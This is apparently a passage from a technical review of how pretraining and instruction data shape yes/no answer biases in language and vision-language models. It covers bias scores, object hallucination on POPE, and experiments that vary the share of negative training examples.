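Each bias score compares the model's answers to two versions of a prompt, one neutral and one with an element that sways people. For example, the neutral version asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to +1, and a positive score means the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's. The table gives scores for three of the biases, averaged over the seeds.

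| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias on valid arguments (judging logic by how believable the conclusion is) | −0.20 | −0.23 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| Framing effect (deciding by how a choice is worded) | +0.52 | +0.47 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Endowment effect (overvaluing what one owns) | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |

For belief bias and the framing effect, the base model made a large difference and the instruction data made almost none. The pattern is less clear for the endowment effect, where the two models tuned on Flan are closer to each other than either is to the other model built on the same base.

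Across all 32 biases, models with the same base had more similar scores than models with the same instruction data. The average distance between two models' scores was 11% shorter within groups that shared a base model than between those groups. It was 4% shorter for groups that shared instruction data and 1% shorter for random groups. The result also held for six models based on Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned without LoRA. By this measure, pretraining mattered about three times as much as the choice of instruction data, but neither divided the models into sharply separate groups.

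Chance accounts for some of the remaining variation. For OLMo with Tulu-2, the standard deviation across seeds averages about 0.10, but a few biases varied much more. The model's score for status-quo bias was −0.53 with one seed, −0.44 with another and +0.27 with the third. Studies of yes-bias usually compare one base model with one tuned version, which makes it impossible to separate variation across seeds from an effect of tuning.

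Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases, but a bias may not appear until after tuning. On belief bias with valid arguments, the untuned OLMo scored 0.04 and the untuned T5 scored −0.03, both close to zero. Tuning made the bias appear, and the base model determined its direction. The conclusion is therefore compatible with Cheung and colleagues' finding that a lean in answers to moral dilemmas appears only after tuning.

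None of the 32 biases is a yes-bias or a no-bias, and the scoring method would not detect one. Suppose, as before, that a model's margin is its evidence plus a constant push b towards one answer. The margins for both versions of the prompt include the same b, so it cancels when the researcher subtracts one margin from the other. A model that gave the same answer to every prompt would score zero on all 32 biases. So the evidence on yes-bias is indirect, because it shows only that pretraining affects how models err in other judgements and might therefore affect yes-bias too.

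The swap is also a limited test of instruction data, because nobody chose Tulu-2 and Flan for their shares of "yes" answers. If the shares are similar, exchanging the datasets would leave a yes-bias unchanged even if the share determined it. A direct test has to vary the share itself, as researchers have done with models that answer questions about images.

### Models that saw objects everywhere

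These vision-language models connect an image encoder to a language model, and developers then tune the combination on instructions about pictures. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, a test that asks questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" Half of the questions name an object in the picture and half name an absent one. In the easiest version, the absent objects are chosen at random. The rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and hit rate.

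| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 99.5% | 92.9% | +0.92 |
| LLaVA | 99.8% | 90.9% | +0.91 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 100% | 99.9% | +1.00 |

MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to nearly every question. All three scores are higher than the highest text-model score in the earlier comparison, which was +0.84.

Li and colleagues traced part of the problem to the instruction data, which developers had built mostly from one image collection, MSCOCO, where a few kinds of object dominate. When four models trained on such data described pictures in their own words, between 42% and 55% of the objects they invented were among the ten most common of the collection's 80 kinds. The models also invented objects that often appear with those in the picture. In pictures with a dining table, over half of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear alongside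 one. These frequencies help explain which objects a model invents, but not why it affirms nine out of ten absent objects picked at random.

To explain this, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, pointed to a gap in the training data. They compared the instruction data of five models, including the three in the table, and found that none included deliberately misleading instructions. Nearly everything users mentioned in these data was really in the picture, so a model trained on them would see few examples where the right answer was "no".

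Their remedy was a dataset of 400,000 instructions, which GPT-4 wrote from detailed descriptions of the images. Its negative instructions mention an absent object, give an object in the image the wrong attribute, or misstate a fact such as a name or date. Ten annotators checked 500 examples and judged 85% of the answers acceptable, so the training data contain a fair number of errors.

### Varying the share of negative examples

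Liu and colleagues then trained versions of a model on different mixtures of training data and tested them on yes/no questions from their own evaluation set. They report accuracy on the negative questions in ten-point bands, so the bias scores are ranges.

| Positive to negative examples | Accuracy when "yes" is correct | Accuracy when "no" is correct | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 100% | under 10% | above +0.90 |
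| 2 to 1 | 95% | 50–59% | +0.36 to +0.45 |
| 1 to 1 | 92% | 80–89% | +0.03 to +0.12 |
| 1 to 2 | 87% | 80–89% | −0.02 to +0.07 |
| Negative only | 10% | 90–99% | below −0.79 |

This is the clearest evidence that training data can set the bias. Changing only the mixture of examples produced one model that almost always answers "yes", one that almost always answers "no" and several in between.

Something besides the mixture must push the model towards "yes". If the lean depended only on the shares, the 2-to-1 and 1-to-2 mixtures would have opposite bias scores, about +0.4 and −0.4, but the second score is close to zero. The model may have kept part of an earlier lean, or it may overlook wrong details and then accept the instruction, as models do with ungrammatical sentences.

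The evaluation set came from the same source as the training data, so the model had already trained on this kind of negative question. Tests by other researchers are a better guide. On MME, a yes/no benchmark, training on the new data raised mPLUG-Owl's accuracy from 62% to 69% when the answer was "yes" and from 55% to 78% when it was "no". MiniGPT4's accuracy rose from 53% to 58% and from 54% to 68%. Shifting the cutoff between "yes" and "no" could not have raised both accuracies. But neither model had much of a yes-bias on MME to begin with, and both finished with a slight no-bias. The bias score went from +0.07 to −0.09 for mPLUG-Owl and from −0.01 to −0.10 for MiniGPT4.

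On POPE, the retrained mPLUG-Owl still leaned towards "yes". Its bias score, estimated from the rounded accuracy and F1 score (a measure that combines precision and hit rate), was about +0.2 when the absent objects were random, down from about +0.9 for the original model. But it was about +0.5 when the absent objects were common ones and +0.6 when they were objects that usually accompany what is in the picture. The model had learned to reject implausible objects but still tended to accept plausible ones.

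*Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024) offers a reason. It found that the absent objects GPT-4 invented for this training set didn't match well with those that MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl invent on the same images. For example, GPT-4 wrote a negative instruction about a giraffe for an indoor scene, where a model was unlikely to report one anyway. Negative examples help most when the model would otherwise have answered "yes".

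Making the negative examples harder doesn't remove the trade-off between wrongly saying "yes" and wrongly saying "no". *Mitigating Hallucinations on Object Attributes using Multiview Images and Negative Instructions* (2025) used a language model to replace attributes in its questions with their opposites, which produced 14,266 negative instructions alongside 14,291 positive ones. A model trained on both sets did better on questions whose answer was "no" than one trained only on the positive instructions, but worse on questions whose answer was "yes". Some of the gain therefore came from saying "no" more often.

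The form of the negative examples seems to matter too. *THRONE* (2024) trained LLaVA on answers that all began with a list of objects, some marked as absent. The model then invented fewer objects in its free descriptions, but its results on POPE, which uses yes/no questions, stayed about the same.

### Training without a single "true" or "false"

Researchers can also change the bias without meaning to. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, a later model in the LLaVA series, on 1,996 multiple-choice questions about spatial relations, colours, counting and part-whole relations. Each question had one correct option, in a random position, and two wrong ones that differed from it in a detail, such as "left of" instead of "right of". None of the options was "yes", "no", "true" or "false".

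The study then tested the model on the true/false statements about spatial relations mentioned earlier. The original model already leaned towards "true" on these, whichever order the options were in. The next table shows the effect of retraining on different types of question. An answer is consistent if its meaning stays the same when the options swap places.

| Training questions | Answered "true", listed first | Consistent answers | Accuracy, both orders |
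|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74% | 75% | 56.1% |
| All four types | 92–93% | 94% | 53.1% |
| All except spatial | 92–94% | 94% | 53.0% |
| Spatial only | 75–80% | 79% | 56.3% |

Training on questions that had nothing to do with "true" made the model say "true" almost every time. Its answers were highly consistent, so it was following the word rather than its position. The retrained models said "true" even more often when it was listed second, for a range of 92% to 100% across both orders. Only the model trained solely on spatial questions kept roughly its original lean, but it was no more accurate on the statements than before.

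A faulty version of the training procedure produced the strongest bias, with the model answering "true" to 98% to 100% of the statements. About 97% of the positions that this version scored were placeholders for the image, so the training carried almost no information about the answers. The training may have damaged whatever the model used to tell the statements apart, causing it to default to "true". This is plausible because the original model was already close to guessing.

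Other models reacted differently to the same test. LLaVA-NeXT-7B was biased towards a position rather than a word. It picked option A for 79% of the statements in one order and 85% in the other, and only 36% of its answers were consistent. After the faulty training, it too answered "true" regardless of order. Idefics2-8B, which has a different image encoder and language model, gave consistent answers to 93% of the statements, and retraining hardly affected its mild preference for "true". The same examples can thus create a strong bias towards "true" in one model and barely affect another, which fits the conclusion of Itzhak and colleagues that the starting model matters.

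Yang, Liu and Wei (2025) found in *Data Selection Matters* that image models tend to pick up position biases from their instruction data, and that existing methods for choosing a smaller set of examples don't prevent this.

Before retraining, LLaVA-1.5-7B leaned toward "no" on POPE. It answered "yes" to 38% of the questions about random objects, compared with 95% for the 2023 LLaVA, though it was tested on fewer questions and possibly with a different prompt. The table shows its results before and after retraining on all four question types, with the correct procedure.

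| Absent objects | | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Bias score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Before | 75% | 1% | −0.24 | 86.7% |
| | After | 89% | 10% | −0.01 | 89.3% |
| Likely companions of what is shown | Before | 75% | 11% | −0.14 | 81.8% |
| | After | 89% | 35% | +0.23 | 77.0% |

The retraining removed a no-bias on the easy questions but created a yes-bias on the hard ones. Testing only on the easy questions, which ask about random objects, would have made the retraining look successful. Training only on correct answers produced most of the same shift, so ordinary instruction tuning on multiple-choice questions may change this bias as a side effect.

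### From pictures to facts

The questions about pictures have right answers, so in that respect they are closer to factual questions than the moral dilemmas are. But models are often uncertain about them because they can't make out the picture, while a language model answering from memory is uncertain because of gaps in what it learned. The dependence on the mixture of examples should carry over to models answering from memory, because it follows from how training matches frequencies, but the size of the effect may not. The models in these experiments are also small, at 13 billion parameters or fewer, and most date from 2023 and 2024.

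Yu and colleagues did something similar with text models when they retrained attention heads. In the terms of the mixture experiment, they used only positive examples. As on POPE, the retraining corrected the bias on one set of questions and reversed it on another.

Equal numbers of true and false statements would therefore not be enough to balance training data for factual questions. Suppose that 70% of the biology statements and 30% of the history statements in a balanced set are true. By the formula at the start of this section, a model that tells the subjects apart will learn a margin of +0.85 on unfamiliar biology questions and −0.85 on unfamiliar history questions. If the subjects were equally common, its overall bias score on a similar test would be zero, but it would still guess "yes" on unfamiliar biology questions and "no" on unfamiliar history questions.

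The false statements also have to be plausible. If most of them are as implausible as the giraffe in the living room, the model can reject them without knowing the facts, and it will keep accepting the errors that people make. Including the negation of every statement would stop the model from treating "not" as a sign that the answer is "no".

To find out how much pretraining contributes, researchers could combine the two designs by tuning several base models on each of the five mixtures, with several seeds, and measuring the margins on facts that the models had not seen in tuning. Average margins should be similar among models tuned on the same mixture if instruction data determine the bias, and similar across mixtures for the same base model if pretraining does. The 1-to-2 mixture did not produce the expected no-bias, which suggests that both would play a part.
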